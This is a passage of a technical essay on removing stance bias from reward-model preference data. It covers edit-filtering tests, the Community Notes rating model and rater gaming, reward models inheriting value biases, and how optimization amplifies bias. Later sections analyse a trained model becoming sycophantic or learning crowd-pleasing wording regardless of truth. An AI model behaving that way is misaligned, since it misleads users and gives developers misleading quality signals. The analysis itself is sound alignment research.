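Developers can probably avoid this problem by treating changes in wording and changes in content as different kinds of evidence. Edits that change only the wording can keep the label from the edit history, but those that change the content need new labels from annotators on both sides of the issue, who should judge a specific quality such as accuracy or evidential support. To sort the edits, the developer needs a test of whether the meaning has changed.

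### Embedding similarity

The easiest test to run is a similarity score like the one used to filter the Kialo corpus. Modern versions use an embedding model, which converts a text into a vector. These scores detect a change of topic well, but they are much worse at detecting a change of position, which matters most here.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares a paraphrase and a simple negation of the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People considered the paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", almost equivalent to the original. Eight of nine embedding models scored it as less similar to the original than the negation, and the ninth scored the two the same. One model gave the paraphrase 0.82 and the negation 0.94, so a similarity threshold of 0.8 would keep both. No threshold on any of the nine models would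 keep the paraphrase and remove the negation.

Cao then tested eight models on many sentences, each with a close paraphrase and a negation. On average, the models scored the paraphrase higher than the negation 77% of the time. The negations all scored between 0.6 and 1. On a harder test that combined negation with antonyms and offered three options, the eight models averaged 59%, compared with 33% for guessing. The best of three larger models built on language models reached 82%.

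*Correlations between Word Vector Sets* (2019) found that similarity scores computed from individual word vectors were too high for antonyms and negated sentences, and too low for sentences that expressed the same meaning in entirely different words. A similarity filter with these errors would remove thorough rewordings and keep revisions that reverse the meaning. In a small test with biomedical sentences, *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) found that every model scored negations and antonyms higher on average than pairs that experts had rated as highly similar.

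Similarity scores are especially likely to miss small changes in a long text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grants that are identical except that one says funding "may be" available and the other says it "may very well be" available. Their similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. Adding or removing a "not" in a chatbot response of several paragraphs could affect the similarity score even less.

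Extra training helps embedding models distinguish negated sentences. Cao used 200 examples to give more weight to the parts of each vector that responded to negation, which raised average accuracy on the harder test from 59% to 74%. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) trained an embedding model to place negated sentences further apart, and its scores then correlated with human ratings at 0.72. Neither method was designed to detect hedges, narrower claims or loaded words.

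A simple word comparison can catch some of the changes in meaning that these models miss. The two versions share most of their words, so a program can list the words that differ and flag any pair in which "not", "may", "all", a number, a group name or a link has changed. It will flag many harmless edits, but a person can check those quickly.

### Entailment and stance

A text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Language models can judge this, and testing it in both directions shows what kind of change an edit made:

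- If each version entails the other, the literal claim is the same.
- If only the original entails the revision, the edit weakened or broadened the claim. "Reduces" entails "may reduce", but not the other way round.
- If only the revision entails the original, the edit strengthened or narrowed it. Helping people navigate the world is one way of helping them function.
- If the versions contradict each other, the edit reversed the claim.

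This is more informative than one similarity score, but it doesn't detect a new connotation, and it will miss a new link if the model compares only the sentences. The model also needs the earlier claims as context. Replacing "it" with "rent control" doesn't change the meaning for someone following the debate, but without those claims the model may classify the revision as not entailed by the original.

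None of the studies described here measured how often the two-way entailment test is wrong on revised arguments. Skitalinskaya, Spliethöver and Wachsmuth mention an earlier system that used entailment to choose among rewrites, but give no error rate for it. Requiring a correct judgment in each direction also makes the test stricter. If a model detected a true entailment 90% of the time and its errors in the two directions were independent, it would pass only 81% of the edits that kept the meaning.

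Another option is to score the stance of each version and take the difference, which is the change in t in the formula. This measures the confound directly and, unlike sorting texts into pro and con, can detect a hedge. But small differences are hard to measure. If each stance score has a standard error of 0.3, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 0.42, which is larger than the shift of 0.4 in the illustration. Averaging over 100 similar edits would reduce the standard error to 0.04, so the method is better for finding which kinds of edit change the stance than for judging single pairs. A scorer may also mistake a clearer argument for a more strongly pro one. The studies described here give no error rates for this check either.

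### Human judgment

People can notice all of these changes, but not always reliably. Crowdworkers rated how well BART's edits preserved the original meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant moderate differences and 4 minor ones. The edits chosen mainly for fluency and argument quality averaged 3.65, although their average embedding similarity to the originals was 0.95. Edits can therefore have a nearly perfect similarity score and still differ from the originals in ways that readers notice.

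The crowdworkers probably often rated identical texts below 5, the score an unchanged claim should get. Another way of choosing candidates left 31% of claims unchanged, compared with 2% for the first method, yet its average rating was only slightly higher, at 3.73. If the crowdworkers had rated the unchanged claims correctly, the changed ones would have averaged about 3.2, much lower than the 3.65 for edits by the same model under the first method, which seems less likely. Giving annotators some identical pairs would show how often they report differences that aren't there.

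Experts who classify edits agree much more often. The two researchers who sorted the 600 revisions into eight types disagreed on only 29, a kappa of 0.89. The researchers who built the corpus checked Kialo's recorded reasons for 440 revisions. Their kappa with each other was 0.84, and their agreement with the records was 0.82 and 0.76. Most of the confusion was between typo corrections and clarifications, the distinction that matters most for a strict filter. In both studies, though, the researchers judged the edits themselves, and other annotators might agree less.

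The developer could also test the edit with questions like those about background features in the nuclear-weapons experiment. The developer would show each version to a different random group of readers and ask about things the edit should not have changed, such as how sure the writer seems, which side the writer is on, and how many places the claim applies to. A difference in the average answers would show that the edit gave readers information beyond the intended change. With about 400 readers per version, the test would usually detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation.

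One can also test whether annotators' opinions affect their choices without deciding whether the edit changes the meaning. In the illustration, con annotators chose the hedged edit 67% of the time and pro annotators 47.5%. About 100 independent labels from each camp would usually reveal a difference that large. Collecting that many labels is too expensive for every pair but affordable for each type of edit. The test can't detect a change that both camps like or dislike equally, but such a change doesn't create a stance confound.

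### Which edits to keep

The table applies these checks to the eight types of edit from the Kialo sample and three others. "Keep" means the label from the edit history can stand, "relabel" means equal numbers of annotators from each side should compare the versions on the quality named, and "drop" means the pair should not be used to train a model of quality.

| Edit | Example or description | What else may change | Decision |
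|---|---|---|---|
| Copy editing | "Insure" becomes "ensure" | Usually nothing | Keep |
| Disambiguation | "It" becomes "rent control" | Nothing, if the context makes the reference clear | Keep, and show annotators the context |
| Reframing | The same claim in other words | Emphasis or scope | Keep if each version entails the other and both sides prefer the revision about equally; otherwise relabel for clarity |
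| Simplification | Shorter sentences, or less information | Scope and reasons, if information is lost | Keep if only the structure changes; otherwise relabel for clarity and completeness |
| Specification | "Function better" becomes "navigate the world better" | Scope | Relabel for clarity and relevance |
| Elaboration | A new fact or reason | Premises that annotators may dispute | Relabel for support |
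| Corroboration | A link to a study | Evidence | Relabel for support, after checking that the source backs the claim |
| Neutralization | A loaded word becomes a neutral one | Connotation and strength of stance | Relabel for tone |
| Adding or removing a hedge | "Reduces" becomes "may reduce" | Strength of stance | Relabel for accuracy if evidence can settle which version is right; otherwise drop |
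| New name for a group | "African American" becomes "Black" | Connotation and beliefs about the writer | Drop |
| Reversed or replaced claim | A "not" appears, or the text makes a new point | The stance or the whole argument | Drop |

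## Separating quality from viewpoint with a statistical model

A developer who inherits a finished dataset may be unable to collect controlled pairs. If the dataset records who gave each label, she can instead look for annotators who usually disagree and give more credit to responses that both sides like. X (formerly Twitter) does this in Community Notes, where users write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts. Other users rate the notes, and an algorithm uses the ratings to choose which to publish. The algorithm's only information about the raters' politics is their past ratings.

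### The Community Notes model

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm under the project's original name. A rating counts as 1 if the rater found the note helpful and 0 if she did not. The model predicts the rating that rater u gives note n:

Predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the global mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
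- i_u is the rater's leniency, or how much more readily than others she calls notes helpful.
- i_n is the note's intercept, the helpfulness that leniency and viewpoint do not explain.
- f_u · f_n is the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's viewpoint. It is positive if they are on the same side, negative if they are on opposite sides, and zero if either is neutral.

The model estimates all these numbers from the ratings by minimizing its squared prediction errors. It assigns similar viewpoints to raters who judge the same notes alike.

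The last two terms have the same form as the utility used for same-stance pairs, but here the model infers both stances instead of taking them from a survey or a grader. In a choice between two responses, the global mean and the annotator's leniency cancel, so a version for preference labels would be

P(annotator a prefers A to B) = σ(i_A − i_B + f_a · (f_A − f_B))

If everyone who rated a note is on one side, the ratings don't show whether they liked its quality or its viewpoint. The model handles this by penalizing large values, with a penalty five times as heavy for intercepts as for viewpoints (0.15 times the square, versus 0.03 times the square). When all the raters are at +1, the model attributes five-sixths of their support to viewpoint and one-sixth to the intercept. A note therefore needs support from both sides to get a high intercept. X published notes with an intercept of at least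 0.40.

### Why the neutral point matters

Suppose 80% of raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20% have −1. Suppose also that the global mean and every rater's leniency are zero, and that scores can fall outside 0 to 1.

| Note | Intercept | Viewpoint | Score from raters at +1 | Score from raters at −1 | Average over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.58 |

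B has the higher average because most raters share its viewpoint, but A has the higher intercept. B's intercept of 0.1 is halfway between 0.9 and −0.7, so it equals the average score B would get from an evenly divided pool. Ranking notes by intercept gives the two camps equal weight, however many raters belong to each.

This result depends on where the model puts the neutral point. If we subtract 0.6 from every rater's viewpoint, the camps move to +0.4 and −1.6, and the pool's average viewpoint becomes zero. If we also raise B's intercept to 0.58, every predicted rating stays the same, but B now ranks above A. Both versions fit the ratings equally well, so the fitting procedure favors the one with the smaller total penalty. Which one that is depends partly on the number of raters and notes, which has nothing to do with quality.

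*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the model recovers each note's helpfulness as the numbers of raters and notes grow, if raters report honestly and their average viewpoint is known. A developer who knows some annotators' opinions could set the neutral point midway between the two camps instead of letting the penalties determine it.

### How well the published notes worked

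Wojcik and colleagues tested the model by surveying Twitter users who were not contributors. Everyone saw a post that contributors had annotated. A randomly chosen control group saw only the post, while a treatment group also saw a note, and both groups said whether they agreed with the post's main claim. A third group rated how helpful the note was.

In December 2021, the survey had 7,387 respondents and used 38 notes. People who saw notes chosen by the model were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by the earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful". The model's notes also scored higher on helpfulness than notes chosen by the baseline methods, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

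A second survey in April 2022, with 15,935 respondents and 46 notes, found a smaller reduction of 26%. About 64% of respondents found the notes helpful, including nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans. The researchers had used the December survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to inflate the chosen algorithm's result, so the April figure is probably more reliable. However, the April survey may have included notes that scored too low to publish, which could have made the effect smaller.

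The surveys measured whether notes changed readers' minds, not whether the notes were accurate, so a note that wrongly persuaded people to doubt a true post would have counted as a success.

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, asked ten independent evaluators to judge 80 notes from before X adopted the model and 80 from afterwards. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). There is broader agreement about the notes the model classifies, but it classifies a smaller share of notes as helpful or unhelpful than the earlier rule did.

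### More than one line of division

The model gives each rater and note a single number for viewpoint, so it can represent only one kind of disagreement. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) tested whether one number is enough by predicting ratings withheld from the model. The typical error was 0.377 with no viewpoint term, 0.309 with one dimension, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. Adding a second dimension therefore improves the predictions, but a third helps very little.

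A further test shows that the second dimension helps predict ratings across topics, so it does more than identify them. Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions without notes about COVID or Ukraine, then predicted how the same people rated notes on those subjects. Adding the second dimension reduced the prediction error by 0.064 for COVID and 0.070 for Ukraine, and randomly shuffling raters' positions on it removed the gain. They interpret the first dimension as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions. The second label is less certain, because the dimension that predicted ratings across topics did not clearly match the one they had labeled trust in institutions.

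They then examined notes with many ratings that caused little disagreement between left and right. X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. Adding the second dimension to the model would show that one group of raters likes the most divisive notes and another does not, whereas the one-dimensional model makes them look mildly unhelpful to everyone. These notes would still not be published, because their intercepts remain low.

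The main disagreement in preference data may be about something other than stance. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, warn that extra dimensions could capture writing style, tone or humour. Among annotators of chatbot responses, even the first dimension might separate people who like long answers from people who like short ones. The model would then remove the effect of that taste and leave a stance effect in the intercept. To check for this, the developer needs to know the opinions of at least some annotators and compare them with the estimated viewpoints.

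### Raters who adapt to the system

The model can find agreement across viewpoints only if raters report what they think. Since September 2022, X has let contributors write notes only after their ratings have matched notes' eventual outcomes often enough. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after this change. The share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

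They interpret this as minority raters moving towards the expected outcome. They also prove that when raters do this, the intercepts of at least some notes converge to the wrong value, however many ratings X collects. The cause is less certain because Bertani and colleagues found that the estimated viewpoints had already started to become less polarized in March 2022.

Annotation projects can create the same incentive by paying or keeping people according to how often they agree with the majority. They can also remove disagreement afterwards. The original Birdwatch algorithm excluded raters who matched its provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, and this and other filters removed about half of all raters and ratings.

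Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable they are. They fit the model, measure how much each person's ratings vary around its predictions for that person, and refit it with more weight on people whose ratings vary less. Someone who consistently disagrees with the majority keeps her influence. Reweighting reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%. This does not show that the resulting scores are closer to the truth, because the researchers tested their predictions against other ratings, not fact-checks.

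People can also coordinate their ratings to fake agreement between opposing camps. In simulations on the core model, Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, estimated that fewer than ten added ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold. The simulations left out X's other safeguards. In response, X began recalculating scores using only ratings it had requested from contributors, and withholding notes whose scores changed too much. A project that assigns responses to annotators at random has similar protection, because annotators can't choose which responses to target.

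### True claims that one side rejects

If note B in the illustration is accurate, but the raters at −1 reject it because it contradicts their beliefs, its intercept is still 0.1. A misleading note that appeals to the majority could receive the same ratings, so the model would give both the same intercept. A note containing a mistake that both camps believe can also get a high intercept. Accuracy raises the intercept only if people on both sides recognize it and rate the note higher for it.

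Some evidence suggests that intercepts rise with accuracy in general. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research by Solovev and Pröllochs (2025) in which the odds of a helpful rating were 2.33 times higher for notes that linked to an outside source. Notes that linked to highly biased sources received fewer helpful ratings, whichever side the source favoured. This general tendency doesn't help an accurate note that one side rejects anyway.

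Another reply is that a note can go unpublished without being judged false. Wojcik and colleagues made the model cautious because they thought showing a bad note would do more harm than missing a good one. This defence works much less well for a reward model, which has to score every response, because training would push the language model away from the kinds of response that score low.

A developer could avoid this by treating responses with a low intercept and a strong viewpoint as undecided and leaving them out of the training data. But this would remove the most data on the topics where stance matters most. X published 27.2% of notes about scams, compared with 9.0% of those about COVID and vaccines and 6.7% of those about immigration. Where evidence can settle a claim, it is better to have experts check accuracy separately and use the intercept for qualities such as clarity and tone.

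### Using the scores as a reward

The intercepts could also be used to train a language model, an approach called reinforcement learning from community feedback. The model would write notes, people with different viewpoints would rate them, and each note's intercept would be its reward. Selvam and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues (2025) on bringing language models into Community Notes. None of the studies described here trained a model this way, so they do not show whether the method works.

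During training, a reward model has to score new responses that nobody has rated. Selvam and colleagues tested a similar step by training a small neural network to predict a note's intercept and viewpoint from its text, and found it reasonably accurate. The network was not given the post that the note was about or the contents of any links, so it could not have checked whether the note was correct. A language model trained to get high scores from such a network might learn wording that both sides tend to approve of, whether or not its claims were true.

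The reward model might also learn to avoid taking positions. Wojcik and colleagues found that the notes with the highest intercepts tended to have viewpoints close to zero. If a user asks for the best case for rent control, a reward based on those ratings could favour a balanced overview over the requested argument. Comparing only responses that take the requested side would reduce this problem.

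### Telling the reward model who is judging

A developer who knows each annotator's stance can give it to the reward model along with the prompt and response. The model then learns a score r(x, y, c), where c is pro or con. In the 80/20 illustration with a pro and a neutral response, pro annotators preferred the pro response by 0.5 and con annotators preferred the neutral one by 1.5. Averaging the two differences with equal weight gives the neutral response the correct lead of 0.5. Pooling the choices of an evenly divided panel gave it a lead of only 0.4, because pooling averaged the probabilities before converting them into a score.

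Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how well this kind of model performs when annotators' objectives are correlated with the prompts they see. One group of annotators judged helpfulness and the other harmlessness, so the groups differed in objective rather than stance. The data came from a version of HH-RLHF to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels, so that both objectives covered both kinds of prompt. Across training sets of 30,000 examples, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often the objective matched the type of prompt, from 50% to 100%.

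The researchers compared three reward models:

- The base model received the objective as an extra input.
- The multihead model first summarized the text without knowing the objective, then used a separate scoring component for each objective.
- The adversarial model added a network that tried to guess the objective from the summary, and training rewarded summaries that made this difficult.

When objective and prompt always matched in training, all three models scored below 55% on test examples that combined them differently, little better than guessing. Accuracy improved as the training data included more mismatched examples. The multihead model did better than the base model, and the adversarial model did better still, especially when the match was strong. Knowing the annotator's objective was therefore not enough unless the groups' prompts overlapped.

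In another experiment, they tested what happens when two features of a response usually occur together. They generated labels from a formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three-quarters, and varied how strongly the two were correlated in the training data. They then ran one test with the same correlation as training and another in which the more truthful response was worse at following instructions.

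| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, features in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

An ordinary test would barely reveal the problem, since accuracy in the middle column falls by less than two points. The actual correlation in this dataset, UltraFeedback, is 0.63. Stance and quality could be correlated in the same way if the language model that wrote the responses argued one side better. The reward model would then have difficulty learning how much each matters, even if it were given every annotator's stance.

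### When nobody recorded who the annotators were

When preference data lacks annotator identifiers, an annotator's stance is hidden context, meaning that it affects the labels but is not an input to the model. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks responses by Borda score, or average win rate.

Ranking responses by their average win rate can place one response above another that most annotators prefer. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, while 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of its rivals 60% of the time, so its average is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 0.7. B ranks first, although most annotators prefer A. If C were not in the dataset, A would rank first. The order can therefore depend on which other responses the developer included.

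Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 0.4 and their favourite wins. Collecting numerical ratings instead of choices changes what the model estimates, because a least-squares fit recovers each response's average value. But the larger camp still has more weight in an average, which is why B beat A by 0.58 to 0.50 in the Community Notes illustration.

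Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range suggests that the labels depend on something the data doesn't record. When they trained such a model on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF, it detected the conflict between the two objectives. Penalising responses with a wide range of predicted scores made the model much less likely to favour responses in which a user had tricked a chatbot into answering a harmful request.

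The same caution could reduce a stance effect. In the Community Notes illustration, B's scores range from −0.7 to 0.9 while A's stay at 0.5, so a cautious ranking would favour A. But the range doesn't show why annotators disagree, so a developer wouldn't know whether she was penalizing a controversial stance, an unusual style or a confusing question.

### What the data must include

| Method | What the dataset must record | Which labels it needs |
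|---|---|---|
| Community Notes model | An identifier for each annotator | Many labels per annotator, and several per response from people with different viewpoints |
| Reward model that knows the annotator's stance | Each annotator's stance | Labels from both sides on every kind of prompt and response |
| Distributional preference learning | Nothing about the annotators | Ordinary preference labels |

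The Community Notes model is the hardest to apply to existing preference data. Wojcik and colleagues kept only notes with at least five ratings and raters who had made at least ten, which left an average of 18 ratings per note. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that in preference datasets, often only one person has labelled each pair. One label is not enough to separate a response's intercept from its viewpoint. The developer would have to predict both from the text, so that the estimates for each response could also draw on labels for similar responses.

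Even several labels per response may not be enough if one camp is small. In an 80/20 pool, five randomly chosen annotators all come from the larger camp 33% of the time, and ten do 11% of the time. When this happens, the model's penalties largely determine how much of a response's support counts as quality rather than viewpoint.

Suppose ten annotators rate a response, eight from one camp and two from the other, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 around the model's predictions. The intercept then has a standard error of about 0.2 before any penalties, which is half the gap between A and B in the illustration. Five annotators from each camp would reduce it to 0.16, and forty in the original proportions would reduce it to 0.1. These figures are for the case where the annotators' viewpoints are known, but the model has to estimate them from the same ratings, so the actual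 uncertainty is larger.

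## Training the reward model and testing it for stance

Like revision pairs, same-stance pairs contain no information about how to rank one side of a dispute against the other. A reward model trained only on these two kinds of pair still scores every response, so it will still rank the sides. That ranking depends on the language model the developer started from and on what else the reward model learned in training.

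### Why the pairs leave a gap

Take any reward model r and shift its scores by an amount c in the direction of each response's stance t(y), which is +1 for pro and −1 for con. The new scores, and the new difference between two responses to the same prompt, are

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c · t(y)

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) − r(x, B) + c · (t(A) − t(B))

If A and B share a stance, the last term is zero, so the Bradley-Terry loss is the same for every value of c. If A is pro and B is con, the difference changes by 2c. For two equally good arguments, c = 0.5 gives the pro side a predicted win rate of 73% and c = −0.5 gives it 27%, though both values fit the training pairs equally well.

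The constant can also differ between questions. The labels fix two responses' relative scores only if a chain of comparisons connects them. If annotators compare only same-stance pairs on 100 questions, the responses form at least 200 unconnected groups.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) prove in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that, with enough comparisons, a neural network fitted this way approaches the true rewards up to an additive constant. But the guarantee covers only reward differences between the kinds of responses that annotators compared with each other. If annotators never compared responses with opposing stances, the constant can differ between stances.

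In a real network, no single parameter stores the offset c. Training changes weights that the model uses to score all responses, so the offset can change while the model is learning something else. If good revisions on both sides tend to cite economists, and con arguments cite economists more often, a model that learns to reward such citations will also raise the con side's scores relative to the pro side's.

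### What pretraining supplies

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined how much the reward model retains from that language model. They used ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama, to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", and with communion, such as "love".

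For positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for a Llama-based model. One developer had trained a reward model of each kind on the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

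Before any preference training, the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B already differed in the same way in the probabilities they assigned to these words. Because reward training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(β·r), the log of the ratio of two models' probabilities can serve as the reward that would turn one model into the other. Christian and colleagues computed a version of this reward for turning Gemma into Llama, weighted towards words that at least one of the two models was likely to produce. Of about 85,500 vocabulary items, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest.

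They also trained their own reward models on the two families with identical data and settings. The difference recurred and was "surprisingly durable" as they varied the source and quantity of the data.

One-word answers about what is great are very different from arguments about rent control, and a difference between two model families doesn't show which is neutral. Still, identical labels produced reward models with different values, which suggests a simple test. A developer can train reward models from two base models on the same pairs and compare their scores for opposing arguments. Where the two rank the arguments differently, the pairs probably don't determine the ranking. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both base models may have started with the same leaning.

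Reward models seem to share some leanings. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' scores for the possible answers to opinion questions with the views of different sociodemographic groups. How closely a model matched people's opinions overall depended mainly on the model. But the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was similar across models, with a rank correlation of 0.67 on one of the two datasets. Switching to another base model would not remove a leaning that the models share.

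### A political leaning from labels about facts

In an older experiment, reward models developed a political leaning from training data with almost no political content. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, used three sizes of the Pythia language model to train reward models to score true statements above false ones. The four training datasets covered facts about entities, school science, common misconceptions and obvious everyday facts. The researchers searched the data for political content, found it in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed it.

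The test set, TwinViews, contains 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, each pair on the same topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them, with instructions to keep style and length similar. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size. Three open reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also favored the left-leaning statements.

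The leaning varied widely by topic. Each number in the table is the study's overall effect plus its adjustment for that topic. Positive numbers mean right-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so only the signs and the order within a column are comparable.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
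| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

A single left-right constant would not describe these models, so a developer has to measure the offset question by question.

Accuracy may explain some of the left lean. If a left-leaning statement about the climate is also more accurate, a reward model trained for truthfulness should prefer it. That explanation is harder to apply to labor unions. Fulay and colleagues also asked whether false statements and right-leaning ones might share wording patterns, such as more negations. A simple model that uses only short word sequences reproduced the lean on the everyday facts but not on the other three datasets, and they leave the cause open. The reward models are small and old by current standards, but it is still useful to train a model for one property and then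 test it on opposing statements that the labels never covered.

### Three ways to fill the gap

The most direct remedy is to add some mixed-stance pairs and have a balanced panel label them. With the utilities from the 80/20 illustration, when two arguments are equally good, pro annotators choose the pro argument 88% of the time and con annotators choose it 12% of the time. A panel with equal numbers of pro and con annotators therefore chooses each argument half the time, and the reward model learns to score the two equally.

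The panel has to be close to balanced on each question. If 60% of the annotators were pro, the pro argument would win 58% of the time and gain an undeserved lead of 0.31. Even a balanced panel understates differences in quality, and it does so more here than when one response was neutral. A pro argument that is better by 0.5 wins only 55% of the time, for a lead of 0.21. It is therefore better to learn quality from same-stance pairs and to set the offset using mixed-stance pairs that are already matched on quality. With 200 independent labels from each camp, the estimated lead on a question has a margin of error of about 0.13. Covering 100 questions this way takes 40,000 labels.

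A balanced panel produces contradictory labels by design, and these may lead a reward model to learn spurious cues such as text format. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025), which describes reward models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to have this effect in early experiments. The paper calls the finding under-studied and gives no figures. A plausible reason is that a model that can't predict the label from the content will use whatever else correlates with it. If each mixed-stance pair has only a single annotator's label, bullet points might by chance be more common among the preferred responses. Having both camps label every pair, and training on the share of votes instead of one vote, should reduce this risk. Liu and colleagues also report that stating the relevant preference alongside each pair helped to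 avoid such conflicts.

Their own pipeline shows how large datasets can lose the pairs that matter for stance. Language models rated only 6% of the pairs as highly controversial, and the human annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. This selection probably makes the labels more reliable, but it gives pretraining more influence over disputed questions.

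Cross-prompt comparisons, in which annotators compare answers to different prompts, can also connect the groups. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't require both answers to address the same prompt. Sun and colleagues show that, under fairly general conditions, answers to different prompts differ more in reward than answers to the same prompt, so the better one is easier to identify. In their worked example, doubling the spread of rewards raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 78%. In experiments with six language models, cross-prompt labels produced better reward models than same-prompt labels, especially where the answers to a given prompt were similar in quality.

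Those experiments used existing reward models in place of human annotators, so the results don't show how well people would do at this unusual task. The comparisons also help little with stance. If annotators from the 80/20 pool compare arguments about rent control with an equally good answer about soup, the pro argument wins 64% of the time and the con argument 36%, so the reward model scores the pro argument 1.14 higher than the con argument. The comparisons do determine the offset, but the offset reflects the pool's opinion. A developer who uses them still needs a balanced panel on every disputed question.

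The third remedy is an explicit constraint. The developer adds a penalty to the training loss for each question q:

Penalty = λ · Σ (average score of pro responses to q − average score of con responses to q)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Labelling stance-swapped rewrites as ties has a similar effect, but the penalty acts only on averages, so one response in a pair can still score higher when its argument is better. The penalty assumes that pro and con responses are equally good on average. Where evidence favours one side, it would teach the reward model to ignore that evidence, so the developer should apply it only to questions on which the assistant is meant to be even-handed. None of the studies described here compared these three remedies on stance.

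### How optimization enlarges a small bias

A small offset might seem harmless if the reward model judges quality well otherwise. But developers use the scores to change what a language model writes, and Shapira and colleagues work out exactly how much of an unwanted feature this adds. Let g be 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it does not. Their application is agreement with a user's false belief, but the result holds for any feature, including taking the pro side. For the ideal solution to the reinforcement learning problem,

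Change in the share of responses with g = 1 is Cov(g, e^(β·r)) / E[e^(β·r)]

The covariance and the average are over the starting model's responses to one prompt, and β is the strength of optimization. The feature becomes more common if it is overrepresented among high-scoring responses.

Suppose a language model agrees with a false claim in 20% of its responses, and the reward model scores agreeing responses 0.5 higher than corrections. At β = 1, the share of agreeing responses rises to 29%, and at β = 4 it reaches 65%. If the starting model agreed only 1% of the time, the same gap and β = 4 would raise the share to 7%. Reward bias therefore does the most harm where the starting model already gives both kinds of response often.

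For best-of-N selection, the change is N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than a given response. The change depends only on the order of the scores. If every agreeing response scored even slightly above every correction, the share of agreeing responses would rise from 20% to 59% with four candidates and 97% with 16. Real scores overlap, so the share would rise more slowly.

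The average gap predicts the direction of change only when optimization is weak, because stronger optimization gives more weight to the highest scores. Suppose all agreeing responses score 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 5. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.5, so weak optimization makes agreement more common. By β = 1, the few corrections that score 5 dominate, and agreement becomes less common. A few very high-scoring sycophantic responses can likewise outweigh many decent corrections.

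### From labels to the reward gap

The same analysis traces the gap back to the labels. With unlimited data and an unrestricted reward model, only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can create a gap between the two groups. Shapira and colleagues summarize these comparisons with a mixed-pair bias statistic:

B(x) = average of log(p / (1 − p)) over mixed pairs

where p is the probability that annotators choose the agreeing response. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators correctly, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when B is positive.

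Counting wins can give the wrong answer. Suppose the agreeing response wins 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the mixed pairs, and 1% of the time in the other tenth, where it is outrageous. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but B is about −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours correction.

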